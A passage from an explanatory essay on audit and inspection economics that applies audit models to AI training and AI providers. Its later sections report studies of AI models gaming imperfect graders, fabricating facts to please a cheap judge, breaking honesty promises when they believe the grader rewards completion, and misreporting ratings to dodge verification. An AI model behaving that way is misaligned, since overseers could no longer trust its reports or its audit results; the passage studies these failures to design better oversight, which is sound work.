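These figures assume that the planner knows how much each laboratory expects to gain. Dai and colleagues do not make this assumption, so their planner has to use a record that the agents can distort to estimate how often each would win. They solve this by letting agents object to the estimates. If the planner overestimates laboratory A's chance of winning, she audits A too seldom, and the others object because they would lose turns when A exaggerates. If she underestimates it, she audits A too often, and A objects.

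With this addition, the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The total value lost through misallocation stays below *K*² for *K* agents, or 9 for three laboratories. With a fixed audit rate *p*, the loss is guaranteed only not to exceed *K*(*K* − 1)/*p*, which is 60 for three laboratories at a rate of 10 per cent.

However, the savings appear only in very long relationships. The audit formula includes a safety factor of 4(1 + *K*²) to allow for errors in the estimates, which is 40 for three agents. The formula also depends on the lowest value for which the planner will hand over the resource. If that minimum is 0.1 and each laboratory wins a third of the time, the planner must audit every winner whenever about 1,200 or fewer rounds remain, and so would save nothing in a relationship of 1,000 rounds. The rising schedule is a useful principle for shorter relationships,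 but the guaranteed version is too cautious for them.

A principal who can end the relationship may also prefer to monitor less when termination is near. Fahim and colleagues study a firm that the investor closes once losses have used up its financial slack. In their model, preventive monitoring is most intense when the firm is at an intermediate distance from closure, because a firm with plenty of slack needs less monitoring and a firm close to closure has less value left to protect. Fahim and colleagues note that Piskorski and Westerfield found a similar peak for monitoring that detects lies.

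The contractor table shows how many audits are needed to keep the contractor honest. These models also cover whether honesty is still worth the expense. Some evidence fits the predicted rise in monitoring as a successful firm gets into trouble. Fahim and colleagues cite studies in which venture capitalists increased their oversight after poor performance and company boards met more often after the share price fell. That evidence does not establish whether oversight then declines in firms close to failure.

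### Audit-free periods and random checks

*Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance* (Ravikumar and Zhang, 2011) models a tax authority's version of the problem. A taxpayer starts with a low income, which rises permanently at a random time, and he may hide the increase. An unemployed worker who finds a job but keeps claiming benefits is in a similar position.

Without audits, the authority can discourage a person from hiding a rise in income only by treating him less generously the longer he reports a low income. This also hurts people whose income is still low, and the harm grows with time. An audit that confirms the low income lets the authority restore the generous treatment. The benefit of an audit therefore grows with the time since the last one, while its cost stays the same.

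The best policy in the model is a cycle. The authority promises not to audit a taxpayer until he has reported a low income for a set period, and then audits him at random. If he passes, a new audit-free period begins. If the audit wrongly finds a high income, the authority penalizes him and continues to audit him at random. The audit-free period is longer when audits are more expensive, but the authority eventually starts auditing no matter how expensive they are.

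Ravikumar and Zhang also discuss models with different audit patterns. In Wang's model, where each year's income is independent of the last, the authority audits in every period if audits are cheap enough and otherwise never audits. Popov limits how badly the authority can treat a taxpayer, so audits have no effect on someone who has already reached that limit, just as the threat of termination has no effect on a contractor with no more work to lose. Ravikumar and Zhang set no limit on punishment, so audits in their model always remain effective.

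Varas and colleagues study firms that worry about their reputation rather than dismissal, but the best policy can likewise combine an inspection-free period with random checks. Waiting saves money because the regulator would learn little from inspecting again soon after an inspection, when quality is unlikely to have changed.

Varas and colleagues suggest a simple way to run the combined policy. The regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms, which it leaves alone, and another of firms that it inspects at random. When a firm's time on the first list runs out, the regulator either inspects it at once or moves it to the second. The length of that time can depend on how the firm did in its last inspection. Achim and Knoepfle give the real example of the US workplace-safety regulator, which leaves at least two years between inspections.

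An editor should be careful about copying this gap in inspections. A firm that neglects its quality during the gap may still have poor quality when inspections resume, so the neglect can be detected and punished later. A contractor's notes are separate pieces of work, so lies in one month's notes need not show up in the next month's. If the editor promises never to audit the notes sent in March, the contractor can lie in all of them without risk. The editor can safely promise not to audit during March only if an audit in April can also cover the March notes.

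Long gaps between audits can also change what agents believe about the audit rate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov 2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit often. A detected violation ends the relationship. Each period without an audit makes the firm more confident that the inspector lacks capacity. After enough such periods, any firm that is not committed to compliance will break the rules, even if the inspector has ample capacity and is trying as hard as it can.

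Suppose a contractor thinks it equally likely that her editor audits half of all notes or only a tenth, and that she always has 100 to lose. At first she expects an audit rate of 0.30, above the 0.114 needed to deter her from lying. After six consecutive notes without an audit, she is 97 per cent sure that her editor audits only a tenth. The rate she expects has then fallen to 0.111, which is low enough to make lying worthwhile.

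An organisation could guard against this by bringing its possible audit rates closer together. If the two rates were 40 and 20 per cent, the contractor would still start by expecting a rate of 30 per cent, but no run of missed audits could bring that expectation below 20 per cent. Lukyanov similarly finds that, among inspection systems with the same initial average, a higher minimum rate keeps expected audits higher during a long silence. He cautions that the silence needed to guarantee violations can be very long when the firm is patient.

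A clean audit can restore the firm's belief that the inspector is active, but only if the firm knows the audit took place. If an editor checks a note, finds nothing wrong and doesn't tell the contractor, the contractor will think nobody checked it.

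## Whether the threatened audits are carried out

The audit rates worked out so far deter lies only if the principal carries out the audits. Suppose an editor promises to audit a quarter of her contractors' notes, and this deters every false note. Each audit then costs her 4 and finds nothing. Because she knows this beforehand, she would save money by skipping the audits, and a contractor who realises it has no reason to be honest. Economists call this the commitment problem. When the time comes to audit, the principal would rather not follow the policy that was best to announce.

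Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, gives the example of an employer who sometimes phones customers to check on a sales representative. The employment contract typically doesn't mention how likely such a call is. Even if it did, the employer could cut costs by checking carelessly. Khalil allows that a principal with a long relationship and a reputation to protect, such as a regulator, may still audit as promised.

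Without a binding promise to audit, some agents lie and the principal audits some reports. In the loan example with an output of 100 or 20, suppose the investor decides whether to audit only after he sees the report. An audit costs him 10 and brings in an extra 80 if it exposes a lie, so he breaks even when one low report in eight is false. If fewer were false, he would never audit, and every entrepreneur with an output of 100 would lie. He would audit every low report if more were false, and then nobody would lie.

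Crescenzi (2013), in *Essays on Optimal Contracts with Costly State Verification*, derives formulas for how often, in equilibrium, the investor audits and the entrepreneur lies when the investor cannot commit to audits. When the investor needs 50, he audits 87.5 per cent of low reports, and an entrepreneur with 100 lies one time in seven. If the investor could commit, he would audit slightly less, 85.7 per cent, and nobody would lie. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, likewise finds that audits are more likely when the principal cannot commit to them.

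The entrepreneur bears the loss when the investor cannot commit to random audits. She keeps 5 on average, the same as if he audited every low report, whereas she would keep 5.71 if he could commit. For this loan, random audits therefore save nothing unless the investor can bind himself. For the smaller loan, where he needs 30, the lack of commitment loses her only 0.24 out of 28.57.

### The inspection game

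*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to two AI models in training. The solver answers questions, and the auditor decides whether to check the answers. Economists call this kind of contest an inspection game. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | what the solver gains by misbehaving | 0.4 |
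| *r*<sub>A</sub> | solver's reward if an audit clears its answer or no audit takes place | 1 |
| *r*<sub>M</sub> | solver's reward if an audit condemns its answer | −1 |
| *r*<sub>catch</sub> | auditor's reward for catching a bad answer | 1 |
| *r*<sub>audit</sub> | auditor's cost for any audit | 0.1 |
| *r*<sub>fp</sub> | auditor's further cost if the answer turns out to be honest | 0.5 |

An audit always reveals the truth in the basic version. A solver that misbehaves gains 0.4 but loses 2 if the auditor checks, so misbehaviour stops paying once the audit rate reaches 0.2. The auditor gains 0.9 by checking a dishonest answer and loses 0.6 by checking an honest one. Audits therefore pay only while fewer than 60 per cent of answers are honest. In general, the two sides balance at

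audit rate = Ω / (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>M</sub>)

honesty = (*r*<sub>catch</sub> − *r*<sub>audit</sub>) / (*r*<sub>catch</sub> + *r*<sub>fp</sub>)

or 0.2 and 0.6 with these payoffs. If the solver were always honest, the auditor would stop checking. The solver would then misbehave, the auditor would check everything, and the solver would become honest again. An auditor bound to a rate slightly above 0.2 would keep the solver honest all the time, so a binding promise would raise honesty from 60 to 100 per cent with hardly any more audits.

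The formula for honesty contains only the auditor's payoffs. If the principal raises the solver's penalty from 1 to 3, an audit lowers a dishonest solver's payoff by 4 instead of 2. The audit rate then falls to 0.1, while honesty stays at 0.6.

| Change to the payoffs | Audit rate | Honest answers | Dishonest answers that escape an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 32% |
| Solver's penalty rises to 3 | 10% | 60% | 36% |
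| Auditor's catch reward rises to 3 | 20% | 83% | 14% |
| Both | 10% | 83% | 15% |

The harsher penalty on its own leaves anyone who relies on the answers slightly worse off, because more of the bad ones get through. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this "paradox of penalties" is an old result about inspection games.

Khalil's 1991 model seems to contradict it, since both lying and auditing shrink towards zero as the penalty becomes very large. The difference arises because Khalil's agent pays the penalty to the principal, who therefore gains more from each successful audit as the penalty rises. That resembles the last row of the table, where the solver's penalty and the auditor's reward rise together. A penalty that nobody collects, such as dismissal, doesn't give the principal this reason to audit.

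The prediction that honesty won't change at all also assumes that both players respond to small differences in payoff and settle at rates that leave the other exactly indifferent. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, higher penalties reduced inspections but also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. Learning systems may not settle at such rates either. Audits fall when honesty is above 60 per cent, misbehaviour then rises, and the two rates can keep cycling. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training so that the solver stays honest without constant audits.

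### Training a programmer and its auditor together

One experiment tested the idea on programming problems, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver either writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that should expose a bug or stays silent. Running both the program and the test showed whether the solver was right and whether the auditor had caught a real error.

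Training alternated between the two models over 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. Some sets penalised bad programs more heavily, for example, and others rewarded the auditor more for catching errors. The controller favoured sets that had recently given good results but kept trying the others. It scored results by giving the most credit for a correct program, some for a caught error, a little for declining to answer, and a heavy penalty for an undetected error.

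The researchers compared this with three baselines. Two trained both models with fixed rewards, one using zeros and ones and the other using the controller's default set. The third trained only the solver, for the same total number of training steps.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
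| Fixed zeros and ones | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards cut these wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues call hallucinations, by 52 per cent compared with the best baseline. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the hallucination rate was 56.8 per cent, against 84 per cent for the model trained with zeros and ones.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining problems it would probably have failed. When the researchers made it answer everything, it failed on 86 per cent of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58 per cent of all problems. But declining also meant that it solved fewer problems overall on LiveCodeBench than the model trained with rewards of zero or one. Another solver, rewarded for declining but trained without an auditor, ended up declining 97.5 per cent of the time.

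The fixed default rewards produced something close to the commitment problem. More than halfway through that run, the auditor stayed silent 99.7 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left the auditor too little reason to keep looking. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 per cent of the samples on held-out problems were still wrong programs. The default rewards also took away 2 points for an unusable test and gave only 1 for a catch, so an auditor that wrote poor tests might have learned to stay silent however many errors there were.

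Each method had only one main training run, so luck may account for part of the difference. The experiment is stronger evidence for adjusting the rewards of both models than for the exact equilibrium. It also depended on tests that could establish whether a program worked, and many other tasks have no such tests.

### Giving the principal a reason to audit

A principal who cannot promise to audit can sometimes write a contract that makes auditing worth her while. Khalil (1997) studies a buyer who does not know a producer's costs. Suppose a city orders buses from a maker whose cost is either 6 or 10 a bus, and pays 10 if the maker reports the higher cost. If an audit then finds a cost of 6, the city recovers 4 a bus, plus any penalty. Before the penalty, that is 200 on an order of 50 buses and 240 on an order of 60. Khalil finds that the best contract requires more output from a high-cost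 producer than a buyer who knew the costs would want. The extra output is wasteful in itself, but it gives the buyer more to recover from an audit.

The investor can do something similar in the 100-or-20 loan. Suppose an entrepreneur who reports 20 pays only 10 if no audit follows, and the full 20 if an audit confirms her report. An audit costs the investor 10, so he nets 10 whether or not he audits, and he is willing to audit even when every report is true. He then needs to audit 88.9 per cent of low reports, and the entrepreneur keeps 5.56 on average, which recovers most of what she lost when he could not bind himself. But an honest entrepreneur who has had a bad year pays more if the investor happens to audit her. With the smaller loan, this arrangement costs more in extra audits than it saves.

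A binding rule is easiest to enforce if it requires an audit of every suspicious report, because outsiders can't easily check whether a promise of random audits was kept. For random audits, Pollrich suggests a mediator. The agent reports to the mediator, who chooses a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much the principal learns before she decides whether to audit.

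### Hiring someone to do the auditing

Another remedy is to give the audits to someone who wants to do them. In the inspection game, tripling the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer raises honesty from 60 to 83 per cent. The average reward per answer rises only from 0.08 to about 0.10, because the auditor finds fewer bad answers.

No catch reward can bring honesty to 100 per cent in this game, because the auditor would then have nothing to catch. If audits wrongly condemn one honest answer in 20, however, and the auditor collects the reward for those too, any reward above 11.5 gives the auditor an incentive to check every answer, even if all are honest. The solver then has good reason to be honest, but the principal pays for audits of every answer and rewards the auditor for mistakes.

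A principal can also use a hired auditor to make a promise that nobody would believe from her directly. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government whose citizens can see certain totals for its tax audits but not how it divides its audit budget among different kinds of return. They show that if the government hands the audits to a manager and ties his pay to those totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to every detail. It does worse if it keeps control and commits to the same totals itself, because once the returns are in it can still shift audits between kinds of return without changing the totals, whereas a manager does what his pay rewards.

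This works only if the government leaves the pay scheme alone and the manager does the job honestly. *Audit the Auditors* (2026) models a stakeholder who relies on an auditor's work and can pay to verify it. The auditor chooses how hard to look, which determines the chance β of spotting a bad case. If verification exposes a miss, the auditor loses *L*. The best choice is

β = (share of bad cases × *L* × *a*) / *k*

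where *a* is the verification rate that the stakeholder has promised and *k* measures how costly effort is. If a fifth of cases are bad, *L* is 40 and *k* is 10, an auditor who faces verification half the time spots 40 per cent of bad cases, and one who always faces it spots 80 per cent. Verification rises with *L* in this model, whereas a harsher penalty in the inspection game leads to fewer audits. The stakeholder moves first, sees that a larger loss makes the auditor more responsive, and commits to more verification to take advantage of it.

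Agarwal and colleagues propose, but did not test, a version for AI training. An auditor model flags the answers from a solver model that it rates as wrong. A more reliable judge, perhaps a person, reviews all the flagged answers and a random share of the others, and neither model can predict which of the others will be reviewed. The auditor then can't hide the solver's errors by flagging nothing, and the principal can penalise both models for an error that the judge finds.

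A principal can also plant errors, an idea that Agarwal and colleagues and the Indian study below both take from the economist David Rahman. If a third party occasionally slips in a false report, the auditor has something to find even when all the real reports are true. In the inspection game, with a reward of 3 for each catch, planting one false answer for about every five real ones would be enough to keep the auditor checking. The planted answers would have to be hard to tell from real ones.

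### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor may have reasons not to report what it finds. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, show that if an agent can win over an auditor easily enough, the auditor becomes useless to the principal, even when sanctions for fraud are very stiff. The result supports using independent auditors from outside the organisation.

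Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of making auditors more independent. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to submit a yearly pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too much pollution could lose the client. The state could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but it considered the reports so unreliable that its review was mostly a formality.

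The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not taking the measurements. Plants that disclosed the price reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew this rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

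In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those from the repeat visits. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also secretly repeated some of those readings to measure false reporting under the old system. Twenty-nine per cent of the readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard, and many of the false figures were just below the legal limit. Such readings were 80 per cent less common under the new system.

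Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a better choice of auditors. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which is consistent with the state reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

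The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depended on the others. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. If the fee were below the cost of measurement, even an auditor the plant had not chosen would have a reason to invent readings. The researchers do have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year brought a further improvement.

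### Too few audits to go round

A principal who intends to audit may still lack the staff to do it. Suppose an editor can do ten audits a month and must again audit a quarter of clean notes to deter lying. She has 100 contractors, and 30 of them have checked their quotations. If the other 70 admit they have not, she receives 30 clean notes and can audit a third of them. A contractor who lied would lose about 3 on average, so everyone stays honest.

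If all 70 lie, the editor receives 100 clean notes and can audit only a tenth of them. Each liar then gains 6 on average and has no reason to stop. The same staff, penalties and contractors can therefore lead to either general honesty or general lying, because each liar lowers the chance that the editor catches the others.

The tipping point is 40 clean notes. In a good month, 45 contractors might finish their checking, and the audit rate would fall to 22 per cent even if nobody lied, which would give the others a reason to start lying. If they carried on the next month, when only 30 had done the work, ten audits would not stop them. The editor would need more than 25 audits to restore honesty, although eight would be enough if nobody were already lying.

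In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang address this by judging each audit policy on the worst equilibrium it allows. They prove that if the budget is no larger than the number of agents times the required rate, everyone lying is an equilibrium under every policy within that budget. With ten audits and a required rate of 0.25, this is true whenever the editor has 40 or more contractors, however she chooses which notes to audit.

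With a budget of 26 audits for 100 contractors, she can rule it out. She promises to audit slightly more than a quarter of the clean notes if she receives the 30 she expects, and to use all 26 audits if she receives more. Even if all 100 contractors send clean notes, she audits 26 per cent of them, so a contractor never gains by lying. In an ordinary month she does about eight audits and keeps the other 18 in reserve, which an accountant who looked only at the audits carried out might cut as waste.

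Das and colleagues also show why the editor should aim slightly above the required audit rate. At exactly that rate, a contractor does equally well by lying or being honest, so everyone might lie. In one of their examples, the required rate is a quarter, and the principal's worst-case payoff is 0.25 at exactly that rate and almost 1.875 just above it.

If the editor could buy any number of audits at a fixed price each, she could audit 26 per cent of the clean notes however many arrived, and extra liars would not lower that rate. Das and colleagues find that, under fairly general conditions, a principal in this position gains nothing by adjusting her policy to the reports.

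A shortage of auditors reverses the usual commitment problem. The editor has enough auditors when almost everyone is honest, but little reason to use them. If everyone lies, 70 of the 100 clean notes are false, so she has a strong reason to audit but too few auditors. Her promise to use the reserve when many clean notes arrive is therefore easier to believe than her promise to keep checking honest people.

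AI tools can search far more reports for signs of trouble, but people may still have to confirm what the tools find. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, argue that when human review is the bottleneck, the tool's false alarms matter as much as how intensively it searches. Suppose an AI tool screens 1,000 reports, 20 of them false, and reviewers who never make mistakes can check ten of the reports it flags.

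| The tool flags | Number of flagged reports | Chance that staff catch a given false report |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of false reports and 5% of true ones | 65 | 12% |
| 95% of false reports and 5% of true ones | 68 | 14% |
| 80% of false reports and 1% of true ones | about 26 | 31% |

If a contractor gains 10 by lying, and would lose that gain and a further 40 if caught, the chance of exposure must be at least 20 per cent to deter the lie. The chance is above 20 per cent with the tool that raises fewer false alarms but below it with the other tool, even though that one finds more of the false reports.

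In the model by Jin and colleagues, a sanctioned firm can change its conduct just enough to require a new investigation. If the regulator invests too little in AI monitoring, it may keep catching the firm while the firm keeps changing its conduct, so the caseload grows but harm does not fall. Once caught, the firm stops making these changes only if the regulator's investment is above a certain level. That level is higher if the firm can also use AI to make the changes cheaper.

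## What counts as a penalty for an AI system

A contractor who fails an audit loses money or future work that she values. It is less clear what an AI system loses, because a language model has no savings and a fine that its developer imposes is only a number in a training program. Whether audits can deter bad work therefore depends on who or what bears the penalty *F*.

| Who bears the penalty | What it loses | How the penalty changes behaviour |
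|---|---|---|
| A company that sells a model's output | Part of its fee | The company expects to earn less if it does poor work |
| A model in training | Reward | The training program makes the penalised behaviour rarer |
| A trained model that knows the audit rule | Points in a score that its instructions tell it to maximise | The model reads or works out which answer scores best |
| A misaligned model that wants to act in the world | Deployment | Misbehaving in a test could cost the model its chance to act |

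### A provider that works under contract

The first case is closest to the earlier examples because the agent is a firm. A hospital that buys summaries of medical records from an AI provider can't see which model wrote them, so the provider can save money by using a cheaper one. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) design contracts that tie the provider's pay to the quality of the output. The buyer first sees a cheap, crude signal, such as the length of an answer. Depending on that signal, the buyer may pay for a better evaluation, such as a person's judgement. The buyer can never charge the provider, so the provider's penalty is a payment it doesn't receive.

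In one of their examples, constant inspection uses up everything the deal is worth. A good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces output worth 2 to the buyer, while a bad model costs nothing to run and produces worthless output. The crude signal looks the same for both, but an inspection that costs 1 tells them apart. If the buyer always inspects and pays 1 for good work, she spends 2 to get something worth 2.

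She can improve on this by inspecting at random and paying more when an inspection finds good work.

| Inspection rate | Payment after a good inspection | Average payment | Average inspection cost | What the buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The provider breaks even on the good model in every row, so it is willing to use that model. The buyer can always gain a little more by inspecting less and paying more, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever inspection is worth using but costs something, provided the buyer can commit to an inspection rate and promise any sum. The reasoning is Becker's, with huge rewards in place of huge fines. Snyder's limit on what an investor can collect with few audits doesn't apply here, because this buyer pays the agent instead of collecting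 from it.

Few real providers would accept the contract in the last row. It pays nothing for 99 of every 100 answers, and the buyer must be able to pay 100 for the remaining one. Saig and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions, each of which guarantees that a best contract exists.

The buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, which rules out huge rewards for passing. If she owes 100 after a good inspection and nothing otherwise, she will prefer not to inspect. She will inspect at random only if the contract leaves her equally well off whether she inspects or not.

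The other restriction is that the buyer never pays more after an inspection than she would have paid without one. This suits work such as programming, where a closer look is more likely to reveal bugs than hidden merits. The provider's incentive then comes from the risk of losing its normal fee. At an inspection rate of 50 per cent, that fee would have to be 2, and the buyer would spend 2.50 on output worth 2. In this example, under either restriction, she can do no better than inspect everything, which leaves her with no net gain. In some other cases, random inspection still saves money under either restriction, and the option to use it never makes the buyer worse off.

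Saig and colleagues also calculated contracts from real test data. For question answering, they used 805 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. The crude signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection compared the answer with one from another model. Under the best contract, the buyer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for those that win the comparison. This makes GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice and leaves the buyer with $1.00 on average, 14 per cent more than under the best contract whose inspections do not depend on answer length.

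The programming part of the study used six OpenAI models and 500 real bug reports. The buyer first runs two tests and can then run eight more. When tests are cheap, she should run the extra ones if the code passes the first two. When tests cost more, she should run them only if the code fails both. When they cost more still, she should never run them. So the best trigger for an audit can change with the price of the audit, even when the work and models stay the same.

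These are calculations from benchmark results and price lists. No provider faced the contracts, and the $1.00 depends on the assumption that each winning answer is worth $2 to the buyer.

A provider can also put up money in advance to back specific promises about what its AI agents will and won't do, as Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) propose in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. A user who notices a breach asks a verifier to examine the log of the agent's actions. With many agents, the relevant facts, such as whether the user gave permission, appear only in the text of the conversation. When Hua and colleagues made agents record these facts in a structured form, the verifier detected a violation in 79.8 per cent of the runs that contained violations.

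That is almost exactly the detection rate of 0.8 in the contractor example. If the verifier examined every run and the provider had to return its gain, a deposit of about a quarter of the gain would be enough to deter a deliberate breach. But the verifier acts only after a user complains, so the provider loses nothing from a breach that no user notices, however large the deposit.

Penalties on a provider affect the model only through the provider's decisions, such as which model to use and how closely to monitor it. They work well against a firm that substitutes a cheap model on purpose. They are less effective against errors the firm doesn't know how to prevent, although they give it a reason to look for a solution.

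### A model in training

In reinforcement learning, a training program has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. A penalty here is a lower score. The model doesn't have to understand or fear the penalty for it to work, because the training program changes the weights directly. The model's wealth doesn't limit the penalty either, since the developer can subtract any number from the score. Becker's argument would then favour very rare audits and a very large penalty.

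*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small model to write answers that a cheap automatic judge would score highly. The paper used the scores of two larger automatic judges as its measure of true quality. It calls the gap between the cheap judge's score and this measure "rent", meaning reward that the quality of the answer does not justify. One cheap judge gave high scores for confident detail whether or not it was true. Models trained on its scores invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in at least 97 per cent of test questions, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training.

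An audit replaced an answer's cheap score with its true score and then subtracted a fine:

score after an audit = true quality − *F* × (unearned reward above a tolerated amount)

Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate from 2 to 20 per cent and adjusted the fine so that the average fine, *p* × *F*, was always 1. If only the average mattered, every combination would work equally well. To compare the combinations, the researchers had other AI judges choose between each trained model's answers and its answers from before reinforcement learning.

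| Audits | *F* | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 70.8% |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Random, 5%, without a fine | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted | 20 | 73.1% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Most of the gain came between audit rates of 2 and 5 per cent. Raising the rate from 5 to 20 per cent quadrupled the number of audits and added another 0.6 points. Rare, severe audits halved the unearned share of the model's apparent improvement, from 41 to 20 per cent, but the judges barely preferred the resulting answers to those produced without audits.

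Wang and colleagues attribute part of the result to erratic training. Each training step used 512 answers, eight for each of 64 questions. At an audit rate of 2 per cent, only about ten answers were audited, and the fines on those were very large. The training method adjusts the model according to how much better or worse each answer scores than the others for the same question. The worst relative score was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 with frequent mild audits and −28.7 with rare severe ones. A few fined answers therefore dominated each adjustment, while most equally bad answers escaped audit and earned their full reward.

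This differs from a penalty on a contractor, who can respond to the threat of a fine without ever having paid one. Nobody told these models about the audits, so only fines that were imposed during training could change their behavior. The practical limit on *F* was how large a penalty training could tolerate, rather than limited liability. A training method that scales down extreme scores might tolerate larger fines, but it would also reduce their effect.

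Another possible explanation is that more audits feed more true scores into training, which could improve the model even without fines. At an audit rate of 5 per cent, true scores raised the win rate by 1.4 points without fines and by 4.2 points with them, so fines seem to account for most of the gain at that rate. The researchers did not test true scores without fines at 20 per cent, where four times as many answers received true scores, so fines may explain a smaller share of the gain there.

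The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the main cheap judge scored it much higher than a second one did. Wang and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5 per cent of the answers the model gave before this training. These audits produced the highest win rate, but as the model changed, the judges disagreed more often and the share of answers audited rose to 8.2 per cent. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, slightly less than the 0.28 points from random ones.

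A model may also respond to a fixed threshold by staying just below it. With targeted audits, 3.7 per cent more answers fell just under the threshold than a smooth pattern would predict, compared with 0.1 per cent more with random audits. The difference could be due to chance, because its 95 per cent interval, −0.2 to 7.6 points, includes zero. Economists find similar clusters of taxpayers just below the income at which a higher tax rate begins.

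All the models had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. The audit experiments used only one pairing of model and judge, with two or three training runs for each setting. The finding that a model learns from a training penalty only if the penalty occurs often enough will probably hold more widely than the exact percentages.

### Learning to please whoever is checking

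A penalty in training might make a model more honest, or it might teach the model to be honest when it expects a check. These two outcomes look the same as long as the checks reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

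Researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks in which they could either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish the task.

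The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Further reinforcement learning had made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader's rewards.

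A model like this responds to a possible audit much as a self-interested contractor does, even on a task where no one is adjusting its weights. Audits can therefore influence answers that nobody checks, as long as the model thinks someone might check them and expects to be rewarded for honesty if they do.

The same trait makes audit results less informative. A model that behaves well to please a grader may behave differently when it believes no grader is present or the grader is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing such a model for a particular failure may teach it only what that grader penalises. Their percentages show that the trait can grow during ordinary training for capability, but they don't describe the version OpenAI released, which was not tested.

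### A model that knows the audit rule

After training, a penalty can influence a model only through what the model has already learned or what it reads. Developers might hope that describing the audits in the model's instructions would be enough.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reporting task in which the audit rule could make lying worthwhile. A model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. In a question about which of two people an employer would hire, the parts include their race, punctuality and experience. A verifier checks a rating by changing the rated part three times and counting how often the answer changes. Every check requires running the model again, so the verifier can check only some of the ratings.

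If the verifier concentrates on the parts that the model calls important, the model scores best by calling every part unimportant. Suppose that changing a part would alter the answer half the time, so the honest rating is 0.5. The verifier tests the part in three trials, and the model loses the square of the gap between its rating and the fraction of trials in which the answer changes. Three trials can't give exactly one half, so an honest rating loses 0.083 on average when the verifier checks it. The verifier never checks a part rated 0 under this rule, so that rating loses nothing.

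The suspicious report here is a rating of 0, because a model gains by giving it falsely, but the rule has the verifier check every rating except 0.

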